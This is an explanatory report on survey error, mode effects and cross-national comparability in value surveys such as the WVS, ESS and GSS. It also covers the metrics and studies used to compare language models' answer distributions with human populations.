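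In the four projects, 20% to 25% of surveys had a statistically significant imbalance, compared with about 5% expected by chance, so bias was common. The imbalance stayed practically the same while response rates fell by seven or eight percentage points a decade, and surveys with lower response rates were no more biased than others.

This is good evidence about sex but rather thin evidence about values, because a survey could interview husbands and wives in equal numbers and still miss the most distrustful people in both groups. The average response rate in these surveys was around 50%, and Jabkowski and colleagues say it is unclear whether their result holds where response is very low, as it is at Pew. They also left out every survey that used quotas or replacements, which would rule out the Philippine survey and probably others in the WVS.

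Cornesse and Bosnjak pooled the results of 69 earlier publications and found that surveys with lower response rates were less representative on two measures. The first was the gap between a survey's figures and an external benchmark such as a census. The median gap within each survey averaged 4.4 percentage points, with averages of 3.7 for probability samples and 5.4 for others, such as online panels that anyone can join. The second measure, the R-indicator, runs from 0 to 1 and falls when some kinds of people are much more likely to respond than others.

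The relationship is weak, though. Response rates accounted for about 8% of the variation in the R-indicator and 2% of the variation in the benchmark gaps. The estimated effect on those gaps was about two points for a difference of 100 points in the response rate. Cornesse and Bosnjak call this effect significant, but its standard error is 1.14, which would normally put it just short of the threshold for significance.

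The two studies therefore conflict less than their conclusions suggest. If Cornesse and Bosnjak are right, the ten-point decline in the ESS response rate would have added about 0.2 points of bias, which Jabkowski and colleagues could easily have missed. Moderate declines in response rates have probably done little to distort the demographic make-up of well-run surveys. Neither study tested whether the same is true of values.

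### Pew's estimates against better surveys

A more direct check is to ask the same question in a survey with a much higher response rate. Keeter and colleagues did this for Pew's telephone polls, which had a response rate of 9%. They compared answers about civic life with the Current Population Survey, a large US government household survey with a response rate of 87%. They compared answers about religion and politics with the General Social Survey, which had a response rate of 61% in 2016.

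| Question | Better survey | Pew telephone polls | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked with neighbours on a local problem | 8% | 46% | +38 |
| Contacted a public official in the past year | 10% | 25% | +15 |
| Took part in a civic or service association | 6% | 15% | +9 |
| Registered to vote (2014) | 63% | 70% | +7 |
| Votes in all or almost all local elections | 32% | 37% | +5 |
| Describes self as conservative | 33% | 36% | +3 |
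| Has no religion | 22% | 23% | +1 |
| Catholic | 23% | 21% | −2 |

The two were also close on party, differing by an average of about 1.5 points over 25 years. Across 14 questions on topics such as income, smoking and health, the average error was three points and the largest was eight.

Keeter and colleagues also studied some of the people who hadn't answered, by matching telephone numbers to voter records. Of the 630 respondents they matched, 20% were registered Democrats and 14% registered Republicans, compared with 20% and 13% of 7,068 nonrespondents. But 49% of the respondents had voted in 2014, compared with 33% of the nonrespondents. People who take surveys seem more likely to vote and join groups, whatever their party.

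Extra effort doesn't seem to solve this. Pew Research Center (2012) ran a standard survey with a 9% response rate alongside one that spent ten weeks in the field and reached 22%. Research Live's *Telephone response rates fall to 9%, says Pew report* reports little difference between their results. It adds that such surveys could overstate churchgoing, so a good match on religious affiliation may not extend to how devoutly people practise.

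Nonresponse may not explain all of the 38-point gap on working with neighbours. To do so, the response rate would have had to be about 52% among people who had worked with neighbours and 5% among everyone else. Some respondents probably also gave the answer that made them look good, or understood the question differently because of earlier questions.

Pew's polls also had too many people who said they trusted their neighbours, which is the most awkward finding for comparisons with AI models. The gaps on this group of civic and social questions ranged from 9 to 38 points. The WVS question on whether most people can be trusted may overstate trust too, since people who are wary of strangers have a reason not to let an interviewer in.

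Good benchmarks are scarce outside rich countries, so the best available check on a survey is often another survey. Glas and Kostenko compared answers about trust and gender equality in 16 WVS surveys in Arab countries with those in 16 surveys from the Arab Barometer, a regional project, mostly from the same or neighbouring years. In 17% of their tests, the conclusion about which people were more trusting or more egalitarian depended entirely on which survey was used. Weighting the samples to resemble each other did not remove the discrepancies, and Glas and Kostenko suspect that some respondents gave the answers they thought acceptable. When two surveys disagree like this, at least one must be wrong, and an AI model that matches one will not match the other.

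### How much error to allow for

For questions closely tied to religion or party, Pew's record suggests a nonresponse error of around three points. The margin of error for a typical WVS sample can add up to three more. A model that differs from a pre-2022 survey result by six points or less may therefore match the public of that time. This allowance comes from carefully weighted American polls, and it is probably too small for countries where interviewers used quotas or replaced most of the households they first selected.

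For questions about trust, helping others and community life, ten points would be a more sensible minimum. The published share of Americans who think most people can be trusted is 37%, but the true share might be below 30%. A developer who starts a review at a ten-point gap could end up investigating an error in the survey on a question like this.

The error matters less for tracking one model over time, since it is the same for every version, but it can reverse a ranking of models by their closeness to the public. Suppose the published figure is 67% and the truth is 50%, as in the example of the two camps. A model at 70% looks closer to the public than one at 60%, because it is three points from the published figure rather than seven. But it is 20 points from the truth, while the other model is only 10 points away.

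## Whether answers can be compared across survey modes, countries and years

People sometimes answer an interviewer differently than they would answer a web form, which survey researchers call a mode effect. Several of the major value surveys have reduced or ended their use of interviewers since 2018. If a country's trust figure falls from 46% in one wave to 41% in the next, the cause may be a real loss of trust or a switch from interviewers to a web form.

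### How the mode changes an answer

People like to make a good impression on an interviewer, so they overstate what they think is admirable and play down the rest, which is called social desirability bias. Pew Research Center (2021) reported that 43% of Americans interviewed by telephone said they attended religious services at least monthly, compared with 33% of those who answered on the web or on paper. The telephone respondents weren't necessarily lying, since someone who claims to go every week may mean "I'm the sort of person who goes to church".

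Self-completion forms also change which answers people see. WVS interviewers can record "don't know" without offering it as an answer, but a web form has to either show that option or leave it out. The ESS leaves it out. *Transitioning the European Social Survey to a self-completion data collection approach* (Hanson, Fitzgerald and Reece, 2025) explains that people who fill in the questionnaire themselves can leave any question blank. The ESS's 0-to-10 scales are horizontal on paper but vertical on the web.

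The order of the options affects answers too, since people reading a list tend to pick something near the top. In 2016 Australia's census moved "no religion" from the bottom of its list to the top, and the share choosing it rose from 24% to 33%. Hackett and Conrad (2026) point out in *Changing survey measures and measuring change* that the share rose by only about three points over the same period in surveys that didn't change their question.

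### Who answers and what they say

Changing the survey mode also changes who takes part, so it is hard to tell whether a difference in answers comes from the mode or from the people. Pew's figures on religion are unusually helpful because they come from telephone polls, a survey that people could answer on the web or on paper, and Pew's online panel, all from 2019 and 2020.

| | Telephone | Web or paper | Online panel |
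|---|---|---|---|
| Attends services at least monthly | 43% | 33% | 32% |
| Has no religion | 28% | 28% | 32% |

The telephone polls differ from both surveys without an interviewer on religious attendance, so the interviewer is the likely cause. The online panel differs from the telephone polls and the web-or-paper survey on the share of people with no religion, even though the web-or-paper survey had no interviewer either. Pew concluded that the panel was missing people who would answer on paper but not online, and that these people are more religious.

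The causes are rarely this easy to separate. During round 10 of the ESS (2020-22), researchers in Great Britain and Finland ran face-to-face interviews alongside a self-completion survey on the web or on paper. Lugtig (2024), in *ESS round 10 mode experiments in Great Britain and Finland*, compared 105 questions and found a median difference of 0.12 standard deviations between the modes. Matching respondents across the two modes on characteristics such as age, sex, education and internet access removed only about 7% of the difference on average.

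This suggests that people answer differently without an interviewer. But matching, like weighting, can't correct for differences between people of the same age and education, so some of the apparent effect of the form may still come from who took part.

### Europe gives up the interviewer

The ESS used only face-to-face interviews for its first nine rounds, to keep mode effects out of its comparisons. Hanson and colleagues say it stopped because of rising costs, falling response rates, a shortage of experienced interviewers and, in some countries, the lack of any company willing to bid for the work. Interviewers also influence answers, and the problem gets worse when fewer interviewers each handle more interviews.

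During the pandemic, nine countries switched to self-completion for round 10 of the European Social Survey (ESS) while 22 kept their interviewers, which allowed an early test of whether survey mode affects answers. Lugtig's *Comparison of ESS rounds 9 and 10* (2024) covers eight countries that switched and 20 that did not. On a trust scale from 0 to 10, the average fell from about 5.0 to 4.5 in the countries that switched, and many more people chose 0. In the other countries, the average changed by only 0.06 points. Agreement that gay men and lesbians should be free to live as they wish rose from 72% to 81% in the countries that switched. Some of that rise is probably due to differences in who took part, since 84% of web respondents agreed, compared with 75% of those who answered on paper.

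Answers to most questions shifted much less. About a fifth of the questions had shifts of roughly 0.2 standard deviations or more, and the correlations between questions hardly changed. The switch therefore has little effect on a study of whether religious people are more trusting, but it matters a good deal when comparing the average level of trust with a model's answer.

Round 12 of the European Social Survey (2025-26) was designed to measure the effect of survey mode by randomly assigning half of a country's sample to an interviewer and the other half to a web or paper questionnaire. Hanson, Fitzgerald and Reece (2026), in *Delivering the European Social Survey's mixed-mode round*, expected 28 of the 31 participating countries to do this, and Cyprus, Israel and Latvia to use only self-completion.

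*You Get How You Ask For*, an early analysis by Verdoes, covers over 15,000 respondents in 13 countries and 96 questions on 20 themes. On average, self-completed answers differed significantly from those given to interviewers. The size of the difference varied considerably between themes, and the most affected themes differed between countries, which counts against applying one correction across Europe. Lugtig had found that the largest shifts were fairly consistent between countries and thought a common correction would probably be enough, but that was based on the few countries that had switched during the pandemic, which is weaker evidence than the random assignment in round 12.

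But random assignment doesn't make the people who respond in each half alike. By the end of January 2026, with two months of fieldwork left, the British response rate was 39% for self-completion and 28% for interviews, according to UKRI's *European Social Survey Round 12 Data collection update January 2026* (2026). Provisional results in Hanson and colleagues' 2026 presentation also suggest that in many countries, self-completion overrepresents highly educated people more than interviews do. The experiment therefore measures the combined effect of who responds and how they answer.

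From round 13 (2027-28), the ESS will use only self-completion. Interviewers may still help people who could not otherwise take part, such as those who cannot read well. The organisers guess that 2% or 3% of respondents will need this help.

### Germany and Switzerland

Germany switched to self-completion for round 10 and back to interviews for round 11, which makes it easier to tell an effect of the mode from a long-term trend. Schanze, Hahn and colleagues (2026) found in *Switching a Face-to-Face Survey to Self-Completion in Germany* that the response rate rose by nine points with the switch, then fell from 36.4% to 26.3% when the interviewers returned. The team also began enclosing five euros with the invitation in round 10, but kept doing so in round 11, so the money alone can't explain the higher response.

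Having more respondents did not make the sample more representative of the country. The share of non-citizens in the sample was 57% of what it should have been in round 9, 41% in round 10 and 51% in round 11. People with little education were badly underrepresented in round 10 and almost as badly in round 11, so the survey mode was probably not the cause.

The answers were also less complete in the self-completion round, where 20.6% of questionnaires had more than 5% of the core questions missing, compared with fewer than 4% in the interview rounds. Schanze and colleagues excluded 588 questionnaires as invalid, mostly because the wrong member of the household had filled them in, which an interviewer would usually notice. However, the comparison isn't an experiment, and round 10 took place during the pandemic.

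The Swiss evidence is more encouraging but narrower. *Transitioning from interviewer-administered to self-administered survey modes* (2025) compares face-to-face, telephone, web and paper surveys from 2012 and 2013 on political interest, boycotts and petitions. Few differences between modes remained after the researchers adjusted for respondents' age, education and similar characteristics, except that telephone respondents were less likely to report boycotting products or signing petitions. The telephone, web and paper surveys covered only French-speaking Switzerland, and an interviewer's presence may affect answers about signing petitions less than answers about religion or sexuality.

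### Did Americans suddenly become less religious?

Before the pandemic, the GSS interviewed most people face to face. For its 2021 round, NORC mailed invitations to a web questionnaire and offered telephone interviews as an alternative. The response rate fell from 59.5% in 2018 to 17.4%. NORC also changed how it drew the sample and how it chose one adult from each household, so even a perfect estimate of the mode effect would not account for the effects of these other changes.

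In that round, fewer Americans than in 2016 said they prayed often, took the Bible literally or had a strong religious affiliation. These measures had been fairly stable for years. The share with no religion also rose by five points between 2018 and 2021.

The sociologist Michael Hout and two colleagues blamed the change of method. NORC had asked some people from the 2016 and 2018 surveys to take part again, so the team could see who dropped out. In 2016, 36% of respondents took the Bible literally, compared with 25% of those who completed the follow-up, according to Religion News Service. Religion Watch's *Current Research* describes an analysis that allowed for such dropouts and found no fall in intense religiosity in 2021, and perhaps a slight rise.

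Ryan Burge, a political scientist who studies Americans without a religion, took the opposite view. He told Religion News Service that people answer more honestly in a web browser, and that the GSS had undercounted the non-religious for years. On this view, the 2021 figure of about 30% corrected the undercount, and it agreed with other surveys.

Both explanations could be partly right. Pew found that people overstated their church attendance to interviewers, and also that an online panel included too few religious people. For the sudden drop in 2021, Hout's explanation has better evidence, because his team knew what the missing people had said earlier.

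In *A Nonresponse Bias Analysis of the 2021 General Social Survey*, Tanenbaum, Geistwhite and Wells found insufficient evidence of a substantial increase in nonresponse bias, including on religion. They compared 2,216 people who answered on the day their invitation arrived with 200 who took at least 30 days. They used the late group to represent the 83% who never answered, but 200 people who did eventually answer can't reveal much about those nonrespondents.

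The share with no religion has since fallen in both the 2022 and 2024 rounds. *Have the Nones hit a ceiling?* (Downey 2026) treats this as a possible real turning point. Interviewers returned in 2022, so some of the fall could be the 2021 mode effect disappearing. But Downey notes a similar pattern in the much larger Cooperative Election Study, which uses online panels, so the levelling-off is probably real even if the 2021 peak was exaggerated.

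The 2022 and 2024 rounds of the General Social Survey combined face-to-face, web and telephone answers. NORC randomly chose whether to offer each person the web questionnaire or a face-to-face interview first. NORC's *What's New in 2024* warns that differences between the rounds since 2021 and earlier ones may reflect real change, the new methods or both, and recommends that publications say so.

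### Whether a question means the same thing everywhere

Answers may not be comparable even when every country uses the same survey mode. A question has measurement invariance if it measures the same thing in the same way across groups, languages or years. This can fail for the WVS question on whether "most people" can be trusted, because respondents have to decide for themselves who "most people" are.

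*How General Is Trust in "Most People"?* (Delhey, Newton and Welzel, 2011) compared answers to the question of whether most people can be trusted with answers about trust in specific groups, such as neighbours and people of another religion. In 41 of 51 countries, "most people" mainly meant people outside the respondent's own circle. The range of people respondents had in mind was narrower in Confucian countries such as China and wider in rich countries, so a Chinese and a Norwegian respondent can give the same answer about rather different groups of people. Some countries' rankings changed dramatically after the researchers adjusted for this.

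Researchers usually test for invariance with several questions that are meant to measure one underlying value. They model each answer as:

answer = *τ* + *λ* × value + error

Here *λ* is how strongly the answer depends on the value, and *τ* is the answer expected from someone whose value is zero on the chosen scale. If *λ* is the same in two countries, researchers can compare how the value relates to age, for example. To compare the countries' averages, they also need *τ* to be the same. Suppose two populations are equally liberal, but a recent scandal makes people in one of them answer a question about divorce one point lower. Their average answers to that question will differ by a point even though the underlying value is the same.

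Political scientists have argued about whether the best-known WVS indices can be compared across countries. These indices combine questions on subjects such as religion, obedience, abortion and gender equality into a few broad dimensions. In *Value Orientations From the World Values Survey*, Alemán and Woods (2016) tested whether answers to the questions relate to one another in the same way in different countries. They found that the measurements were comparable only among a small number of rich democracies. If they are right, a country's place on the WVS "cultural map" partly reflects how its people understood the questions.

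Welzel and Inglehart, who had developed the indices, replied the same year in *Misconceptions of Measurement Equivalence* that the test was the wrong one. They argued that the questions define the index by their content, so answers to them need not correlate within every country, just as a development index can combine income and life expectancy even if rich people don't live longer everywhere. They judge the index by whether national scores relate to things like democracy as the theory predicts, and the scores do.

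This is a reasonable defence of ranking countries by the index. It is less convincing for each country's score, because if people in poorer, less democratic countries read the questions differently, that alone could strengthen the correlation with democracy. It also doesn't help much with AI models. A model's answers can be added up into a score, but nobody has shown that they correlate with one another as people's answers do in any human population. Comparing models with people question by question avoids the dispute over indices, but still requires deciding what "most people" means.

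Rewording a question can also make answers from different years incomparable. In Slovakia's census, the share of people without a religion rose from 15% in 2011 to 25% in 2021, but the 2021 census asked first whether people had a religion at all. According to Hackett and Conrad, the ESS had already found 25% in 2012 with that kind of question.

### Which mode does a model resemble?

It is unclear which human survey mode best matches the way a model is questioned, and the best match may vary from question to question. A model reads and answers questions in text, as a person does when filling in a web form. But developers train assistants to give replies that people rate highly, which may affect their answers somewhat as an interviewer's presence affects a person's. Researchers also usually ask the model for one of the listed letters, whereas a person can leave the question blank.

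The choice of which survey mode to compare a model against can decide the result. A model that averages 4.5 on the ESS trust scale would almost exactly match the average for countries that used self-completion, but would be half a point below the average from earlier interviews in the same countries. Mode can also distort comparisons between countries. Pew's American panel answers online, while its surveys abroad mostly use interviewers, so a model could look closer to Americans than to Kenyans partly because of the mode.

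On an evenly split yes-or-no question, a shift of 0.2 standard deviations is ten percentage points. That equals the limit suggested earlier for reviewing a model, and about a fifth of ESS questions shifted by roughly this much or more. A simple precaution is to compare the model with both halves of round 12. If its answers are 12 points from the interview answers and three from the self-completed ones, it would be premature to say that its values have drifted.

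### Linking an old series to a new one

The standard way to connect two modes is a parallel run, in which a survey team uses both at the same time on random halves of a sample. The difference between the halves estimates the effect of the switch, and researchers subtract it from later results:

linked change = (later new-mode reading − earlier old-mode reading) − (new mode − old mode, in the parallel run)

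If trust was 5.0 in interviews before the switch and 4.3 in a later web survey, the raw fall is 0.7 points. But if the parallel run gives 5.0 with interviewers and 4.5 without, the change of mode accounts for 0.5 points, and the linked fall is 0.2. This adjustment works whether the mode changed who answered or what they said, as long as its total effect stays the same. The effect could change if, for instance, people who dislike web forms gradually get used to them.

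Linking also reduces precision. The British target in round 12 is 1,113 people in each half, so the margin of error on the difference between the halves is again about four points. A linked change involves four samples, and if they were all that size, its margin would be almost six points. Pooling countries would reduce the margin, but Verdoes's results are a reason not to assume the effect is the same in every country.

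The GSS did not run its old and new survey modes side by side when it moved to the web in 2021, so researchers have had to build a link between them afterwards. *Mode Effects and Temporal Continuity in the General Social Survey* does this with mode-specific weights for 2022 and 2024. The weights adjust interviewed respondents and web respondents separately, so that each group matches the demographic make-up of the full sample. Either group can then represent the whole country in a comparison with earlier rounds.

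On 70% of 143 attitude questions, the interview answers were closer to the 2016-2018 results than the web answers were. This supports using the interview answers to continue the old series, but it doesn't show that they are more accurate, since the old and new interviews could contain the same polite exaggerations. The weights correct only for demographics, and NORC advises against analysing a single mode on its own.

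A parallel run can't measure the effect of a change made to both halves. The European Social Survey left the Human Values Scale, which measures priorities such as security and tradition, out of its round 10 self-completion questionnaire because staff were worried about length. For round 12 it introduced a new, gender-neutral version of the scale. If both halves receive this version, comparing them will show the effect of removing the interviewer but not of the new wording. Measuring the effect of the wording would require giving some people the old version as well.

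## How the distance between a model and a population is measured

To compare a model with a population, researchers choose questions, obtain the model's answer distribution and calculate how far it is from the human one. Some of their choices can change the result by more than the difference between two countries.

### Getting answers from a model

Many survey questions make little sense for a model. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues, 2026) used 101 questions from the WVS and left out those about life satisfaction, health or the respondent's neighbourhood. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (Libovický, 2026) kept 143 and made some of them less personal, for instance by changing "your life" to "human life". Models refuse the reworded questions less often, but these differ slightly from the questions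 the human respondents answered.

Even a small rewording of a survey question can affect the results. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, first asked about the "role of God" because one model kept refusing to answer the original question. When they went back to the survey's wording, which asks how important God is, their measure of noise in the answers fell by about a third.

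The next step is to obtain the answer distribution, either from the probabilities of the answer letters or by asking the model repeatedly. Software usually reports each probability as a natural logarithm. In an example from Santurkar and colleagues, an OpenAI model told to answer as a Democrat rated how much easy legal access to guns contributes to gun violence. The logarithms were −0.6 for "a great deal", −0.8 for "a fair amount" and below −13 for the other two options. Raising *e* to those powers gives an answer distribution of about 55%, 45%, 0% and 0%. Santurkar and colleagues left refusals out of this calculation and compared them separately.

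Researchers who ask a model the same question repeatedly have to decide how it picks its words. With greedy decoding, it always takes the most probable next word, so it should give the same answer every time. With sampling, it draws words at random according to their probabilities, as chatbots normally do, and the answers vary.

### Four measures and one example

Suppose a question has four ordered options, from 1 (not at all important) to 4 (very important). Of the people who answer, 10% choose the first option, 20% the second, 40% the third and 30% the fourth. The model's shares are 0%, 10%, 80% and 10%.

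The simplest measure is the mean squared difference, which compares averages. The people average 2.9 and the model 3.0. Rescaled to run from 0 to 1, these averages become 0.633 and 0.667, and the squared difference is 0.001. By this measure the model almost matches the people, even though it picks the third option twice as often as they do and never picks the first. With several questions, researchers average the squared differences.

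The Wasserstein distance is the least movement needed to turn one distribution into the other, counted as the share of answers moved times the number of options they move. With ordered options, it equals the sum of the gaps between the two distributions' running totals. The people's totals are 10%, 30% and 70% after the first three options, and the model's are 0%, 10% and 90%. The gaps are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.2, so the distance is 0.5. The maximum for four options is 3, when every answer has to move from one end to the other. Dividing 0.5 by 3 gives 0.17.

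Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence uses the ratio between the two shares for each option. If *p* is the people's share and *q* the model's, the divergence of the model from the people is the sum of *q* ln(*q*/*p*), which is 0.38 here. The divergence of the people from the model, the sum of *p* ln(*p*/*q*), is infinite because 10% of people chose an option to which the model gave no probability. Researchers therefore have to choose a direction and decide how to treat zeros.

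Jensen-Shannon divergence avoids the infinity by comparing each distribution with the average of the two, which here is 5%, 15%, 60% and 20%. It is the mean of the two KL divergences from that average, which is 0.15 with base-2 logarithms. Its square root, the Jensen-Shannon distance, is 0.39.

| Measure | Result in the example | Largest possible value | Takes account of the order of options? |
|---|---|---|---|
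| Mean squared difference | 0.001 | 1 | yes, through the average |
| Wasserstein distance, divided by its maximum | 0.17 | 1 | yes |
| KL divergence, model from people | 0.38 | infinite | no |
| Jensen-Shannon distance | 0.39 | 1 | no |

The results describe the same two distributions, so a distance of 0.17 in one publication and 0.39 in another may represent the same difference.

Santurkar and colleagues chose the Wasserstein distance because most survey options have an order. If everyone answers "a great deal", a model that always answers "a fair amount" is closer to them than one that always answers "not at all", but KL and Jensen-Shannon divergence are the same for both models. For questions whose options have no order, Wedgwood and colleagues used the share of answers that would have to change for the two distributions to match. On a yes-or-no question, the Wasserstein distance is the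 difference between the model's and the population's shares of "yes" answers, so a ten-point threshold for reviewing a model corresponds to 0.10.

### The two studies behind the method

Santurkar and colleagues called their collection of Pew questions OpinionQA. They used it to compare models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs with the American public as a whole and with 60 groups within it, such as Democrats and people over 65. Their score is one minus the scaled Wasserstein distance, averaged over all questions, so the model in the example above would score 0.83.

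All 60 groups were closer to the general public than any model was. Most models differed from the public about as much as Democrats and Republicans differ on climate change. Models that had only been pretrained were closest to lower-income people, political moderates, Protestants and Catholics. OpenAI's models fine-tuned on human feedback were closer to liberal, wealthy and well-educated people. Santurkar and colleagues point out that these groups resemble the workers who supplied OpenAI's feedback.

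One of the fine-tuned models, text-davinci-003, typically gave more than 99% probability to a single option. It matched the most common answer among Democrats quite well but didn't reflect the disagreement among them, so it gave more than 99% probability to approving of Joe Biden. Comparing only the most common answers would have made it look highly representative of Democrats.

On 500 contentious questions, persona prompting moved most models slightly closer to the group named in the prompt, even though the team counted only the best of three prompts for each question. The improvement was similar for most groups, so the groups that a model had represented worst were still represented less well than others. The models were also inconsistent across topics, and some that were liberal overall were closer to conservatives on religion.

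In *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) extended the comparison to other countries with their GlobalOpinionQA collection. They tested one model trained with Constitutional AI, which uses a written list of principles to guide a model's behaviour.

In the first of three experiments, the questions mentioned no country, and the model's answers were most similar to those from the United States and some European and South American countries. In the second, the prompt asked the model to consider a particular country's perspective, and its answers moved towards that country's but sometimes reflected harmful stereotypes. In the third, translating the questions into another language did not necessarily make the model's answers most similar to those of people who speak that language.

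### What current models answer

More recent models still tend to be closest to rich Western countries. Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, put 47 questions from the European Social Survey to ten commercial models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They avoided the WVS partly because models have probably memorised its questions and results. The human answers date from 2023 and 2024, after ChatGPT's release.

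The models were closest to Swedes and furthest from Bulgarians. The gap between those two countries was 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with at most 0.05 between any two religious groups and 0.04 between people living comfortably and people struggling on their income. The models were also closer to people with more education. Reweighting every country to have the same mix of ages, incomes, religions and so on hardly changed the gap between countries, so differences in the make-up of their populations did not explain it.

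The scores are less useful for comparing models with one another, because answers near the middle of the scale tend to score better on this measure. Claude Opus 4.7 and Mistral Large, which tend to choose such answers, scored highest, at 0.75 and 0.71, while GPT-5.5 scored 0.58. If people spread their answers evenly from 0 to 10, a model that always answers 5 is 2.7 points from them on average, while one that always answers 10 is 5 points away. The first model scores better even though its answers reflect nothing about the people. Wightman and colleagues checked whether this effect explained their main findings about countries and social groups and concluded that it did not, though it may have contributed to the results for Claude Opus 4.7 and Mistral Large.

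Wedgwood and colleagues tested how models' answers to WVS questions change when the prompt indicates a country. They compared answers from GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B with human answers from 13 countries. When asked in English with no country mentioned, the models gave answers that were 0.31 to 0.37 from the human answers on a scale from 0 to 1. The table shows how much closer each prompt brought the models to the human answers compared with this baseline, with a minus sign where they moved further away.

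| Model | Question in the local language | "I am from [country]" | Answer as if from the country | Predict how someone from there would answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

Asking for a prediction reduced the distance most for every model except Claude, for which it did no better than persona prompting. It removed only about a fifth of the distance for GPT-5.4 and Gemini, and Gemini gave no usable answer to about a fifth of the prediction questions.

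The improvement was largest for Jordan in three of the four models, and also large for Egypt, India and China. For GPT-5.4 it was only 0.010 for Great Britain and 0.025 for the United States. Jordanian answers differ more from the models' usual ones, which left more room to improve, so the larger improvement doesn't mean that the models match Jordanians better than Britons. The models were good at predicting some differences, such as people in Arab countries being more religious, but bad at predicting trust in institutions. GPT-5.4 greatly overestimated this trust in India and underestimated it in China, where it is high.

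The study's 21,008 responses are exactly enough for one answer per combination of model, prompt, country and question. A single answer can't match a divided population. On the WVS trust question, a model that always gives the majority answer is 37 points from Americans but only five from Indonesians, because almost all Indonesians agree. Part of the remaining distance therefore reflects disagreement among people that the models could not express.

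Switching language had little effect in this study, but it can matter a lot for a particular question. In *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026), Jian, Mou and colleagues had an older model, Qwen2.5-72B, simulate Jordanians' answers to whether freedom or security is more important. It gave freedom a probability of 100% in English, but in Arabic it gave security 79%, much closer to the 90% of Jordanians who chose security. Across nine older open models and 59 countries, the simulated answers were generally more accurate for richer countries.

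Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, examined whether models are close to the country they most resemble. They converted the answers of 106 models and about 95,000 WVS respondents into scores on ten broad values, such as security and achievement. Most models were further from their closest country than any two countries were from each other. But the models answered the questions in 625 invented scenarios that the human respondents never saw, which may explain some of the distance.

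### How far the method alone can move a model

Differences between human populations provide a scale for judging these distances. Libovický measured the mean squared difference in answers to WVS questions among six countries. The smallest was 0.009, between the United States and the United Kingdom, and the largest was 0.069, between Germany and Iran. The square roots of these values give typical differences of about a tenth and a quarter of the answer scale.

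Libovický then put the questions to four small open models, using some prompts that asked only for a number and others that asked the model to reason step by step first (chain-of-thought prompting). The model from Mistral, a French company, changed the most across these prompts. The table shows how far it and five national populations were from Americans.

| Compared with Americans | Mean squared difference |
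|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 0.009 |
| Germany | 0.016 |
| Czechia | 0.017 |
| Mistral, reasoning first, sampled answers | 0.022 |
| Mistral, number only, sampled answers | 0.041 |
| China | 0.043 |
| Iran | 0.046 |
| Mistral, number only, greedy decoding | 0.094 |
| Mistral, reasoning first, greedy decoding | 0.188 |

Depending on the method, the same model is either almost as close to Americans as Czechs are or four times as far from Americans as Iranians are. Greedy decoding produces larger distances partly because it allows only one answer per question. Asking the model to reason first improved the result when Libovický sampled its answers but worsened it with greedy decoding. Researchers therefore can't correct for either choice by subtracting a fixed amount.

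The choice of measure can also reverse a conclusion. When Libovický asked Meta's LLaMA 3 to answer with only a number, switching from greedy decoding to sampling moved the model closer to Americans by mean squared difference, which fell from 0.098 to 0.073, but farther from them by KL divergence, which rose from 1.71 to 2.99. Libovický also found that mean squared difference takes about 100 sampled runs to stabilize and KL divergence takes several hundred. Most earlier studies that sampled answers used between one and ten runs.

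All these measures treat questions separately, but people's answers to different questions are related. Someone who wants religion to have a bigger role in society may be more likely to think that mothers of young children should stay at home. To test whether models reproduce such relations, Libovický treated each run of the questionnaire as one respondent and calculated how strongly every pair of answers was correlated. The distance between the resulting correlation tables ranged from 0.64 to 0.95 for any two of the six countries.

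With sampling and step-by-step reasoning, Mistral came closest to Americans in its average answers, but the correlations among its answers were 1.62 away from theirs. Its answers were more strongly correlated with one another than those of any of the six populations. Measured by correlations, all four models were further from Americans than Iranians were, though LLaMA's distance from China was 0.93, just inside the human range. The correlations may be strong because each run took place in a single conversation, so the model could see its earlier answers and stay consistent with them. People remember their earlier answers too, but usually less accurately.

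Larger commercial models have similar problems. Nguyen and Ahmad put ten survey questions to 12 models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6, in 30 versions with a neutral, friendly or combative tone. For each model and question, they calculated a noise-to-signal ratio:

(variation between repeated runs + variation between wordings) / variation between models

A ratio above 1 means that the noise in one model's answers is larger than the typical difference between models. The ratio was above 1 in 49 of 117 cases (42%). GPT-4o's ratio exceeded 1 on six of the ten questions, while that of GPT-4o-mini, a smaller model from the same family, did so on only two. The amount of noise can therefore change from one model to the next even when a developer keeps the method constant.

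Nguyen and Ahmad also placed the models on the WVS cultural map. All ten models that could be placed, including four developed in China, fell on the self-expression side. But a change of tone alone moved one model by 2.4 units, about the distance between some countries on the map. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (2026) also places a country's earlier survey waves on this map.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its rating of whether homosexuality is justifiable in 25 of 29 rewordings of the question, but the standard deviation of its ratings was only 1.2 points on a ten-point scale. The noise on this question was therefore less serious than the number of changed answers suggests.

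The two models missing from the map had refused some questions. Llama 3.1 refused to rate homosexuality and abortion in all 30 versions. Wightman and colleagues also had to leave out eight questions that at least one model never answered, many of them controversial. Countries often differ most on such questions, so leaving them out can make a model look closer to a population than it would if it answered.

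### Whether the answers reveal anything about the model

Even a stable answer may reflect the format of the question. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (2023), found that models favoured options with certain labels, such as A. When the researchers shuffled the options to cancel out this bias, the models' answers came close to random choice. The models then appeared to best represent whichever groups had the most evenly spread answers.

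Santurkar and colleagues had also repeated their analysis with the options in different orders, and their overall conclusions held. The two teams used different surveys, so their results are hard to compare directly. Near-random answers also can't explain the results for a model like text-davinci-003, which put almost all its probability on one option. A sensible check is to shuffle the options and see whether the model comes closer to the population than random choice does.

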